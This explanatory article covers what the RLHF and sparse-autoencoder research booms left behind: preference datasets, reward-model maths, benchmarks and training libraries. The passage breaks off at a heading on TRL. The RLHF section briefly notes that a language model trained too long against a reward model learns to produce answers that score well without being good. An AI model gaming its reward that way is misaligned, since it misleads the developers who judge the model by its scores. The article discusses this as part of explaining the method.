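# Tools, datasets and trained researchers left by booms in AI alignment methods

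## The two booms and what can outlast a method

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The field has had more than one method boom, in which a large share of researchers took up one method within a year or two, wrote papers about it, taught it to newcomers, and then turned to something else. The boom in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models towards answers that people prefer, peaked in early 2023. The boom in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that help researchers read what a language model computes internally, peaked in 2024.

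Both booms left behind datasets, software and trained researchers that others still benefit from. Their value depends on what they do, so this section describes the methods first.

### Training a model on human preferences

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model contains a lot of information but isn't yet trained to answer questions. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which went into print in July 2026, compares how two models continue the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in its raw form, names George W. Bush, then continues with Jeb Bush, John McCain and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained further with RLHF and other methods, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

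Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, though, and this is far easier than writing a good one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, names that gap as a main reason why the method works. RLHF starts from a model that has already learned the question-and-answer format from examples, and it then goes in three steps:

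1. Developers collect preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. The label is only relative: both answers may be wrong, and the pair can still be useful.
2. They train a reward model on the pairs. This is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of text. Training teaches it to score the preferred answer above the rejected one, so that it can then score answers no person has looked at.
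3. They train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that the words of high-scoring answers become more likely.

Problems tend to arise in the third step. The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model trained against it for too long learns to produce answers that score well without being good. These answers are often too long. Developers therefore constrain the training, and they still need a decent model to start from.

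Researchers had used RLHF since 2017, first on control problems and later on summarising text, and OpenAI set out the standard recipe for chat-like models with InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that year and presented RLHF as crucial to its success. By early 2023, in Lambert's account, RLHF attracted much of the interest in post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after first training it to predict text. But many companies thought they could skip RLHF and show a model examples of good answers instead. Groups that published their models openly often had to skip it because they could not afford preference data, which cost $100,000 to $1 million.

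Attention has since shifted twice. In May 2023 researchers posted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It had little effect for some months, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training). Two open models of autumn 2023, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, then made DPO the usual choice for open models through 2024. The second shift was to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code a model has written. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term in autumn 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous with its R1 model. R1's reinforcement learning used about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for the initial training of its base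 model. Developers have since used much more computing time on this stage.

These changes affected some parts of RLHF more than others, so a dataset or piece of software can remain useful after the algorithm it was built for is replaced. DPO made the reward model optional but still needed preference pairs. RLVR needs no human preferences where a program can check the answers, but it brought back the loop of generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), a release note for a widely used training library, describes how its code was designed around this kind of turnover.

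### Reading a model's activations

Sparse autoencoders come from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network computes and how. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called activations. Activations carry rich information about the computation, but people cannot interpret the raw lists, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out.

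A single neuron can fire on several unrelated kinds of text, which can defeat the obvious approach of taking neurons one at a time and asking what makes each fire. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

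The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this seldom causes trouble because only a few of the features appear in any one piece of text. If this is right, the readable units are the directions, which researchers have to find.

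An SAE is a small network that researchers train to do so. It approximates each activation x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where each d is a direction in a learned dictionary, each f is a strength that is either zero or positive, and b is a constant offset. One item in the dictionary is a latent; many papers call it a feature. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes the strengths from x. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

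‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using any latents, and the researcher sets its size with α. The penalty drives most strengths to zero for any given token, which is what "sparse" means here.

Take an invented activation with only four numbers, (3, 7, 10, 8), and a dictionary of 32 latents. Suppose that the offset is zero and that the encoder gives three latents a positive strength:

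| Latent | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| A question | 5 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 3, 4, 0) |
| Cooking | 10 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 6, 8) |
| Sum | | | (3, 7, 10, 8) |

The token seems to come from a question in French about cooking. Someone looking only at the second neuron would see a 7 and could not tell that French contributes 4 and the question 3. Infinitely many other combinations of the 32 latents would produce the same four numbers, but the penalty on latent strength steers training towards explanations that use few latents, like this one. Bricken and colleagues also used eight latents per neuron in their main analysis, splitting 512 neurons into 4,096 latents after training on 8 billion activations.

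The SAE yields only directions and strengths, so a person, or more often another language model, writes the labels in the left-hand column by reading passages where a latent is strong and describing what they seem to share. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested such descriptions by having a language model use them to predict how strongly each latent would fire on other text. A perfect description would score 1. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. On average, latents scored much higher than single neurons in the early layers but barely higher in the last one. Some latents were still very specific. One fired almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model gave to "s" coming next.

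The linear probe is a much simpler alternative to the SAE. A researcher who wants to detect one property, say harmful intent in a user's request, gathers examples with and without it, records the model's activations on them, and fits a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Probes take little compute to train, but they detect only properties that somebody has thought to label, whereas an SAE needs no labels and may reveal something nobody was looking for.

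Superposition itself is still disputed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the early evidence for it, some of which he had helped produce. In his preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of the units he examined had one main job. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on what counts as a single job. If the hypothesis holds up, much of the original reason for training SAEs would disappear, but software for recording activations would be as useful as ever, because studying neurons directly also requires it.

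### How the SAE boom rose and cooled

SAE researchers inherited some of their tools from an earlier wave of work on circuits, which are groups of components inside a network that together carry out some behaviour. In a popular test case from 2022, Alice and Bob go to a store, Alice gives a snack to someone, and the model has to supply "Bob". To find the components responsible, researchers used activation patching, which meant copying activations from a run on one sentence into a run on another and watching how the output changed. A 2023 algorithm named ACDC automated the search. Cunningham and colleagues applied the same test case, patching and algorithm to latents. Some of the credit for what the SAE boom left behind therefore belongs to the earlier work on circuits.

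Researchers at the open research group EleutherAI, the safety organisation Apollo Research, the training programme MATS and the Bristol AI Safety Centre published their paper in September 2023, and the Anthropic paper followed on October 4. Both drew on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, but these two papers started the rush. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method up to their own large models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and other groups trained SAEs on open models (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Anthropic also briefly offered the public a version of Claude with its "Golden Gate" latent turned up, which made it talk about the bridge constantly. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, recalled in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team spent most of 2024 on SAEs.

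Enthusiasm for SAEs fell in 2025, when researchers began to compare them seriously with simpler methods. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple baselines could match SAEs on tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. In March, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a researcher who blogs as agarriga reported hearing from colleagues that SAEs simply did not work, but thought this was an overcorrection.

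The weakness took so long to show because most studies had graded SAEs on how well they reconstructed activations, which turns out to be a poor guide to whether they have found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs they tried recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. The true features of real language models are unknown, so the experiment cannot show how bad the SAEs trained on real models are, but it removes a main reason for confidence in those SAEs.

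Interest in SAEs has cooled but not ended. The dates above rest largely on what researchers have said about their own priorities, and the volume of work suggests a less dramatic change. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, an entry in a directory of safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on SAEs and related methods, and the entry is recent enough to list agarriga's post among the critiques. In October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies, many of them from that year. The retreat is clearest in the industrial teams that had led the work, first at DeepMind and then at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic's team had shifted substantially over the past year, away from the long-term project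 of taking models apart into readable components and towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

### What counts as a lasting output

A lasting output is a tool, dataset or trained researcher still in use after attention to the method has fallen. The use must be in work that does not depend on the original enthusiasm. If a student downloads a published SAE to try out a new SAE design, that use does not count, because it would disappear along with interest in SAEs. An auditor's use of the same SAE to find out why a model misbehaved does count, because the auditor is interested in the model and would use any tool that worked.

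Actual cases are less clear-cut. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls SAEs a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, and describes using latents to monitor transcripts of a model's conversations. This is practical use after the peak, but by a company that helped start the boom and already has its own SAEs. The October 2026 issue has a clearer example. It introduces the J++ lens, a technique for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers without an SAE, whose developers put their interactive demonstration on Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse SAE latents.

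The test also distinguishes a fall in attention from a fall in use. Researchers now talk more about RLVR than RLHF, yet Lambert still counts RLHF and its close relatives among the core stages of training a strong model. This continued use makes the leftovers of the RLHF boom hard to assess. A preference dataset that developers use in 2026 may have survived because it is good, or just because developers still need preference data. The doubts about SAEs are greater, so continued use of their leftovers by people with no stake in the method is stronger evidence of quality.

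The booms' lasting outputs include open datasets of preference pairs, which let a team train a model without hiring people to compare answers. They also include code for training models on feedback and for reading or changing their activations. Developers have also released trained SAEs, which saves others the cost of computing, and anyone can look through them on Neuronpedia without writing a program. Each SAE becomes outdated along with the model whose activations it was trained on. The booms also produced researchers who learned their skills on the method that was popular at the time but can move to other subjects.

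## Open datasets of human and AI preferences

Anthropic published HH-RLHF, one of the first general-purpose sets of preference pairs, in April 2022. It is now a poor choice for training a model, but researchers were still analysing it in late 2025. Most training now uses newer sets, which often include parts of older ones, so much of the open data in use today is older data that someone has sorted or relabelled.

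### From a prompt to a label

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe in unusual detail how the chip company Nvidia made a preference dataset. They took prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat-1M, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. Three to five people then independently compared the answers. Each person chose a score from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second much better), with no zero, and explained the choice in a sentence or two. They could reject the pair if they thought both answers were hopeless.

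The researchers then combined the scores for each sample by averaging the three closest together and rounding the result. Scores of −2, −2, −1 and 3 become −2, a clear preference for the first answer. They dropped samples whose three closest scores spanned more than two points, such as −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three run from −1 to 3. Samples that average near zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, stay in the published data, but the team leaves them out when it trains a reward model.

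In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) applied almost the same filtering to an earlier Nvidia set and measured how far the labellers agreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The raw labels scored 0.489. Keeping the closest three scores and dropping the worst disagreements raised this to 0.843, and dropping the ties raised it to 0.878, with 7,118 pairs left. Some of the rise is automatic, because removing scores that disagree must increase agreement. The remaining verdicts are clear, but they could still be wrong.

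### From labels to a reward model

Most reward models learn from such verdicts through the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The probability that a person prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one then depends on the gap between the two scores:

P = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

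Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose that an untrained reward model gets one pair the wrong way round, and that training gradually corrects it. With invented scores and natural logarithms, the loss changes like this:

| Point in training | r(chosen) | r(rejected) | Gap | P | Loss |
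|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Later | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Later still | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising the gap from −1 to 1 cuts the loss by 1.00, while raising it from 1 to 3 cuts the loss by only 0.26. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reward model gets wrong, which is efficient if the labels are right. If a label is wrong and the reward model ranked the pair correctly, the loss is large and training pushes the model strongly towards the labeller's mistake.

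Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 2.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and people can't compare it with a score from another reward model.

The basic loss also ignores how strongly the labellers felt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tried multiplying it by the strength of the preference, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. In the table's second row, the loss for a "much better" pair would rise from 0.31 to 0.94. The change raised the result from 91.5 to 92.7 on the benchmark introduced in *RewardBench* (2024), which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Labels that record strength and reasons, rather than only the winner, can thus serve training methods that nobody had in mind when the labelling began. Software libraries such as TRL need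 only the prompts and the chosen and rejected answers to run the basic version.

### Crowd workers, GPT-4 and specialists

HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 pairs of replies. Crowd workers talked with an early Anthropic model, which offered two replies at a time. In ordinary conversations they picked the more helpful reply. In conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour they picked the more harmful one, and the dataset treats the other reply as preferred. OpenAssistant followed a year later with about 161,000 messages, which volunteers wrote and ranked in many languages. HH-RLHF has an MIT licence and OpenAssistant has an Apache 2.0 licence, so companies can use both with few restrictions. Wang and colleagues criticise these early sets in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper for simple prompts, answers from a narrow range of weak models, and few checks on the labellers.

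These flaws show up in reward models. The HelpSteer2-Preference paper cites two earlier experiments on Chat-Hard, a part of RewardBench that tests whether a reward model can tell a good answer from a better one. Guessing scores 50%. Llama 2 7B models trained on HH-RLHF or on UltraFeedback, a later set, scored below 55%. Llama 3 70B models trained on HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant or Nvidia's first HelpSteer set scored no higher than 60%, while the same model trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. Nvidia made HelpSteer2, so it has an interest in this comparison. The test also puts older data at a disadvantage, because it requires fine distinctions between strong answers and the models of 2022 wrote few strong answers. The older pairs may still teach a reward model to recognise a plainly bad reply.

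UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from autumn 2023, replaced human labellers with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and Nectar has about 183,000 with seven each. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, the open models that made DPO popular, were both trained on UltraFeedback.

But a reward model trained on GPT-4's judgements also inherits its mistakes, and GPT-4 picks the better answer on RewardBench only 86.0% of the time. GPT-4 also favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict what companies do with data labelled by GPT-4.

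Nvidia continued to use human annotators. For HelpSteer, released in November 2023 with about 37,000 rated answers, it wrote longer guidelines, required annotators to pass a training course, and reviewed their work by hand. The weak Chat-Hard result suggests that these measures were not enough. HelpSteer2-Preference added several independent labels for each pair and the filtering described above.

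HelpSteer3-Preference is much larger, with 40,476 samples, and 54% of them cover science and engineering, code, or languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. The science annotators needed a relevant degree, and the code annotators needed experience as software engineers. Nvidia's best standard reward models trained on the set were built on Llama 3.3 70B. They scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous best. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model detects small errors of substance when the worse answer is better formatted. JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers to difficult questions.

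All three HelpSteer sets have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with attribution. To keep HelpSteer3-Preference that open, the team replaced every ChatGPT reply in the borrowed conversations with text from models whose licences allowed it. It also signed a contract with the French company Mistral so that it could publish answers from two of Mistral's models.

### Forty million recycled pairs

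Researchers at the Chinese company Skywork AI took the opposite approach and looked for value in what others had already published. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and named the collection SynPref-40M. They kept 26 million after sorting, in four steps:

1. They started from 80,000 pairs that Skywork had earlier selected from existing open datasets, including HelpSteer2. People checked a portion of them, using search engines, running code, and consulting language models while making the final decision themselves.
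2. They trained a reward model on pairs that language models had verified and tested it on the pairs that people had verified. This exposed its weak spots.
3. They searched the public data for pairs resembling the reward model's mistakes. Language models labelled these, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. The team went through this cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.
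4. For the tens of millions of remaining pairs, they used two reward models to check the original labels, one of them trained only on human-verified data. Language models settled cases where the label looked doubtful.

In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unsorted pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set. But training on about 290,000 of the sorted pairs, 1.8% of the collection, was enough for an 8B reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. The final 8B model scored 92.8% on RM-Bench and 80.0% on JudgeBench, well above Nvidia's results from a few months earlier.

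The sorting worked because people checked the pairs with good tools. A reward model trained on the starting data averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. Adding pairs that people had judged from the conversation alone raised the average to 71.4, a gain small enough to be noise. Adding pairs that people had judged with the help of guidelines, search engines and language models raised it to 74.2. In a separate comparison, sorting by language models alone added 0.1 points.

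The researchers also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the 14 million pairs they had discarded. Adding these swapped pairs to the training data raised the RM-Bench score to 96.0%. However, the researchers did not check the swapped pairs by hand and warn that they may contain noise or unusual opinions.

Reusing datasets also spreads the same material widely. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or used very similar training data. A flaw in a popular source can therefore turn up in many models whose developers never examined that source.

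| Dataset | Released | Size | Labellers | Licence | Main flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | About 170,000 pairs | Crowd workers | MIT | Weak early models, noisy labels, English only |
| OpenAssistant | April 2023 | About 161,000 messages | Volunteers | Apache 2.0 | Simple prompts, few quality checks |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | About 64,000 prompts, four answers each | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use | GPT-4's errors and bias towards its own style, English only |
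| Nectar | November 2023 | About 183,000 prompts, seven answers each | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use | GPT-4's errors and bias towards its own style, English only |
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | About 37,000 rated answers | Trained annotators | CC-BY-4.0 | Poor at teaching fine distinctions, English only |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 7,118 pairs | Three to five annotators per pair | CC-BY-4.0 | Small, English only |
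| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 samples | Over 6,400 people, many of them specialists | CC-BY-4.0 | Answers from models of 2024 or earlier |
| SynPref-40M | 2025 | 40 million pairs, 26 million kept | Language models guided by human labels | Terms of the 40-odd sources | Over 99% contain machine-written text, over 95% English |

Reuse of this kind is better evidence of lasting value than download counts, which are incomplete. The *Anthropic HH-RLHF* page on AIKosh, the Indian government's portal for AI datasets, shows 3 downloads, 68 views and an update in August 2026, but those numbers cover only one mirror. One download by a team like Skywork's can also matter more than thousands by people who never train a model.

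### Why old pairs train new models badly

Preference data becomes outdated as models improve. A pair from 2022 might compare a rambling answer with a coherent one. Current models rarely ramble like that, so training on such pairs does little to help a reward model distinguish between the answers it now has to score. Even HelpSteer3-Preference uses answers from models that were popular in August 2024.

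Each family of models has its own habits of phrasing and its own typical mistakes, and a reward model is more reliable on the kinds of answers it has seen. Developers therefore like to use on-policy data, meaning preference data collected on answers from the model they are training or from a close relative. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it more strictly means data from the latest version of the model. Lambert considers on-policy data particularly important for RLHF, more so than popular datasets that pool answers from many models, though he adds that this need is not well documented.

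He cites a study he co-wrote, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which ran the same reinforcement learning procedure with 17 different reward models. Each run started from an 8B version of Tülu 3 that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences, and that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. DPO on preference pairs had previously raised that average to 60.3. Most decent reward models raised it to about the same level, even though their own benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

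The exceptions were reward models that did not match the model in training. Some had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of Tülu. They were among the best on the benchmark, but the language models trained against them often failed to improve. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model, so even reward models built from a closely related model can be a poor match. Results also fell when a reward model trained only on Skywork's 80,000 pairs scored answers to prompts from the Tülu collection.

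This supports the case for on-policy data only indirectly. The researchers varied the reward model's starting point and its training data as a whole, but did not swap old answers for new ones while keeping the prompts fixed. The Tülu preference data includes answers from Tülu itself, so the fall with Skywork's data could come from the prompts, the answers or both.

Age matters less in other uses, such as best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models on batches of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark score and the results. A reward model's blind spots probably do less harm when it picks from 16 finished answers than when it guides thousands of training steps.

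They advise copying the recipe behind a good reward model rather than the trained model. This suggests that datasets stay useful for longer than reward models. A reward model is tied to the language model it started from, but a developer can reuse the same preference pairs to train a new one on whatever base model is current. Mixing sources also helps. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 63.7 on RewardBench 2 after training on Tülu data, 64.5 after training on Skywork data, and 73.3 after training on both.

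### What laboratories buy

Companies with enough money avoid the ageing problem by ordering fresh comparisons of their own model's answers. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The vendor delivers a batch each week, and the buyer usually has to discard more of the early batches while both sides work out what they want. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Meta collected the preference data for Llama 2 in 14 such batches.

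A buyer of preference data needs working training code and tests before the first delivery, because data that can't go straight into training often becomes stale. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model. A small team that uses open data avoids this expense and the risk of spending half a million dollars to find out that its training setup wasn't ready.

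Little of the purchased data becomes public, and vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers to release it. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. Nvidia comes close because it also publishes its annotation guidelines, but it built its reward models on Meta's Llama models, whose human preference data remains private.

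Open datasets cover only part of what the RLHF boom produced. Outsiders can't measure the private data or tell how much of it still comes from people. Wang and colleagues pointed out in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, although they had the strongest language models available to do the job. Lambert says the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

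### Testing reward models with old pairs

Preference pairs that are too old to train on can still be used as test questions. RewardBench drew its 2,985 tasks from 23 existing sources and became the standard way to compare reward models, but it soon became less useful. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in actual RLHF. By 2025 the best scores had passed 95%, and Wang and colleagues wrote in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that the benchmark was no longer relevant for strong reward models.

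They also pointed to accidental clues. In the mathematics questions, the right answers put the result in a box and the wrong ones put it after the words "# Answer", so a reward model could score well by recognising the layout. Some of the correct verdicts in the Chat-Hard section came from GPT-4, and this favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

RM-Bench reuses RewardBench's prompts with harder pairs of answers. The best reward model scored 70.1% when Nvidia adopted the benchmark, but Skywork later reached 92.8%, so RM-Bench, like RewardBench, now has little room to show improvement. Malik and colleagues instead built RewardBench 2 mostly from new material, with unpublished questions from real users making up about 70% of its 1,865 prompts. A reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores only 25%. Reward models that did well on RewardBench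 scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

### Finding out what the labels taught

Old preference data also records preferences that nobody intended to collect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used SAEs to find these preferences in seven datasets. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. An SAE with only 32 latents then broke down the difference, with about four latents active on a typical pair. A language model described each latent in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimated how much the latent changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length equal.

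The latents captured about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model could predict about people's choices. The researchers checked the latents against a dataset in which labellers had written down their reasons. The reason matched at least one active latent in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for latents picked at random from the inactive ones. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, had found that just five to ten concepts explained much of the signal in each of six datasets.

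In HH-RLHF, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to be preferred. A model trained on such data may learn to sound confident, which fits earlier findings that HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. The method finds only correlations, so it can't prove that labellers disliked the hedging itself, but this hardly matters for training, since a reward model will learn any pattern that predicts the label.

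The most worrying result came from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where the public compares answers from two models. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, far below random guessing, to 46.2%, and its other scores barely changed. Arena's votes also determine a public ranking of models, and with the same correction Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

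Datasets also contradict one another. Flippant jokes help an answer win on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing such datasets may cancel out some preferences or influence a model in unexpected ways, yet Malik and colleagues improved results on RewardBench 2 by mixing Tülu and Skywork data. Both findings can hold because most RewardBench 2 questions have a clear right answer, so people's tastes in humour and tone make little difference.

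Researchers can examine a reward model directly in a similar way. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a built-in SAE. GPT-4o labeled its latents based on the RM-Bench answers that activated them. One latent associated with preferred answers responded to ethical themes such as privacy and respect.

Movva and colleagues put SAEs to practical use on preference datasets left by the RLHF boom. They had to train a new SAE for each dataset, so their work shows that the method is useful, but not that anyone needs the SAEs already released for language models.

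## Software libraries for training on feedback

During the RLHF boom, several groups published free libraries for training models on preference pairs, so that other teams didn't have to write their own code. One of the most widely used is TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. TRL started with the algorithm behind the first RLHF models, and by 2026 developers were also using it for methods that involve no human feedback. By then, the teams behind several early rivals had stopped developing them.

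### What happens in one training step

The standard algorithm of the RLHF boom was proximal policy optimization (PPO). A library that runs PPO repeats the loop of generating answers, scoring them and updating the model thousands of times. Before each update it also makes a comparison. The software calculates how probable each answer is under the model in training (p) and under a reference model (p_ref), usually a frozen copy from before the training began. It then lowers the reward model's score, r, for answers that have become much more probable:

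adjusted score = r − β(log p − log p_ref)

Suppose one answer scores 2.0, but training has made it about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model, a difference of 5 in natural logarithms. A second answer scores 1.5 and has become only 2.7 times as likely, a difference of 1. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a page of early TRL documentation, gives 0.2 as the starting value of β. Subtracting β times each difference gives adjusted scores of 1.0 and 1.3, so the second answer now scores higher. The penalty keeps the model from drifting towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

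PPO also needs a critic, another model that predicts the score an answer will get. The update makes an answer's tokens more likely if it scores above the prediction and less likely if it scores below. PPO limits the size of each update too. With the early TRL settings, the training objective stops improving once a token's probability has moved 20% in the favoured direction.

A PPO run therefore involves four models: the one in training, the reward model, the reference model and the critic. *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025), a paper on speech models, points out that managing them together makes reinforcement learning much more complicated than training on example answers. Generating answers takes up most of the training time, 80% according to the developers of OpenRLHF, a rival library. A good library thus needs a fast text generator as well as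 training code, and has to copy the new parameters to the generator as training proceeds.

### What DPO removed and GRPO brought back

DPO works on preference pairs that already exist, so the model doesn't write anything during training. The loss has the same form as the one for training a reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), where s = β(log p − log p_ref)

DPO computes the score s from the language model itself, so it needs no reward model. It also has no critic, but its original form keeps the reference model. Removing the generation step helped most, because a team could now train on preferences with much the same setup it used for training on examples.

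Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1, brought generation back. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the software compares each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a model gives four answers to a mathematics problem and a checking program marks one right and three wrong, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. The group average replaces the critic, which saves the memory a critic would use. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so many libraries now offer a setting that skips such groups.

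| Part | PPO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes answers during training | Yes | No | Yes, several per prompt |
| Source of the reward | Reward model | None, uses preference pairs directly | Checking program or reward model |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Critic | Yes | No | No |

GRPO's reference model is optional because developers can set β, the weight on the penalty for diverging from that model, to zero. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), a study of seven open-source libraries, found that TRL now does so by default. The penalty matters less when a program checks the final answer, because such a program is harder to fool than a reward model.

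Training on automatic checks differs from RLHF only in the source of the reward, so developers can combine the two. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes runs in which a program checked answers to mathematics problems while a reward model scored open-ended conversations with prompts from UltraFeedback. The only adjustment to the rewards was to divide the reward model's scores by 20, which brought them closer to the program's scale. Developers could therefore adapt RLHF code to the newer method with modest changes, provided that the code was not built too heavily around the reward model.

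### How TRL kept up

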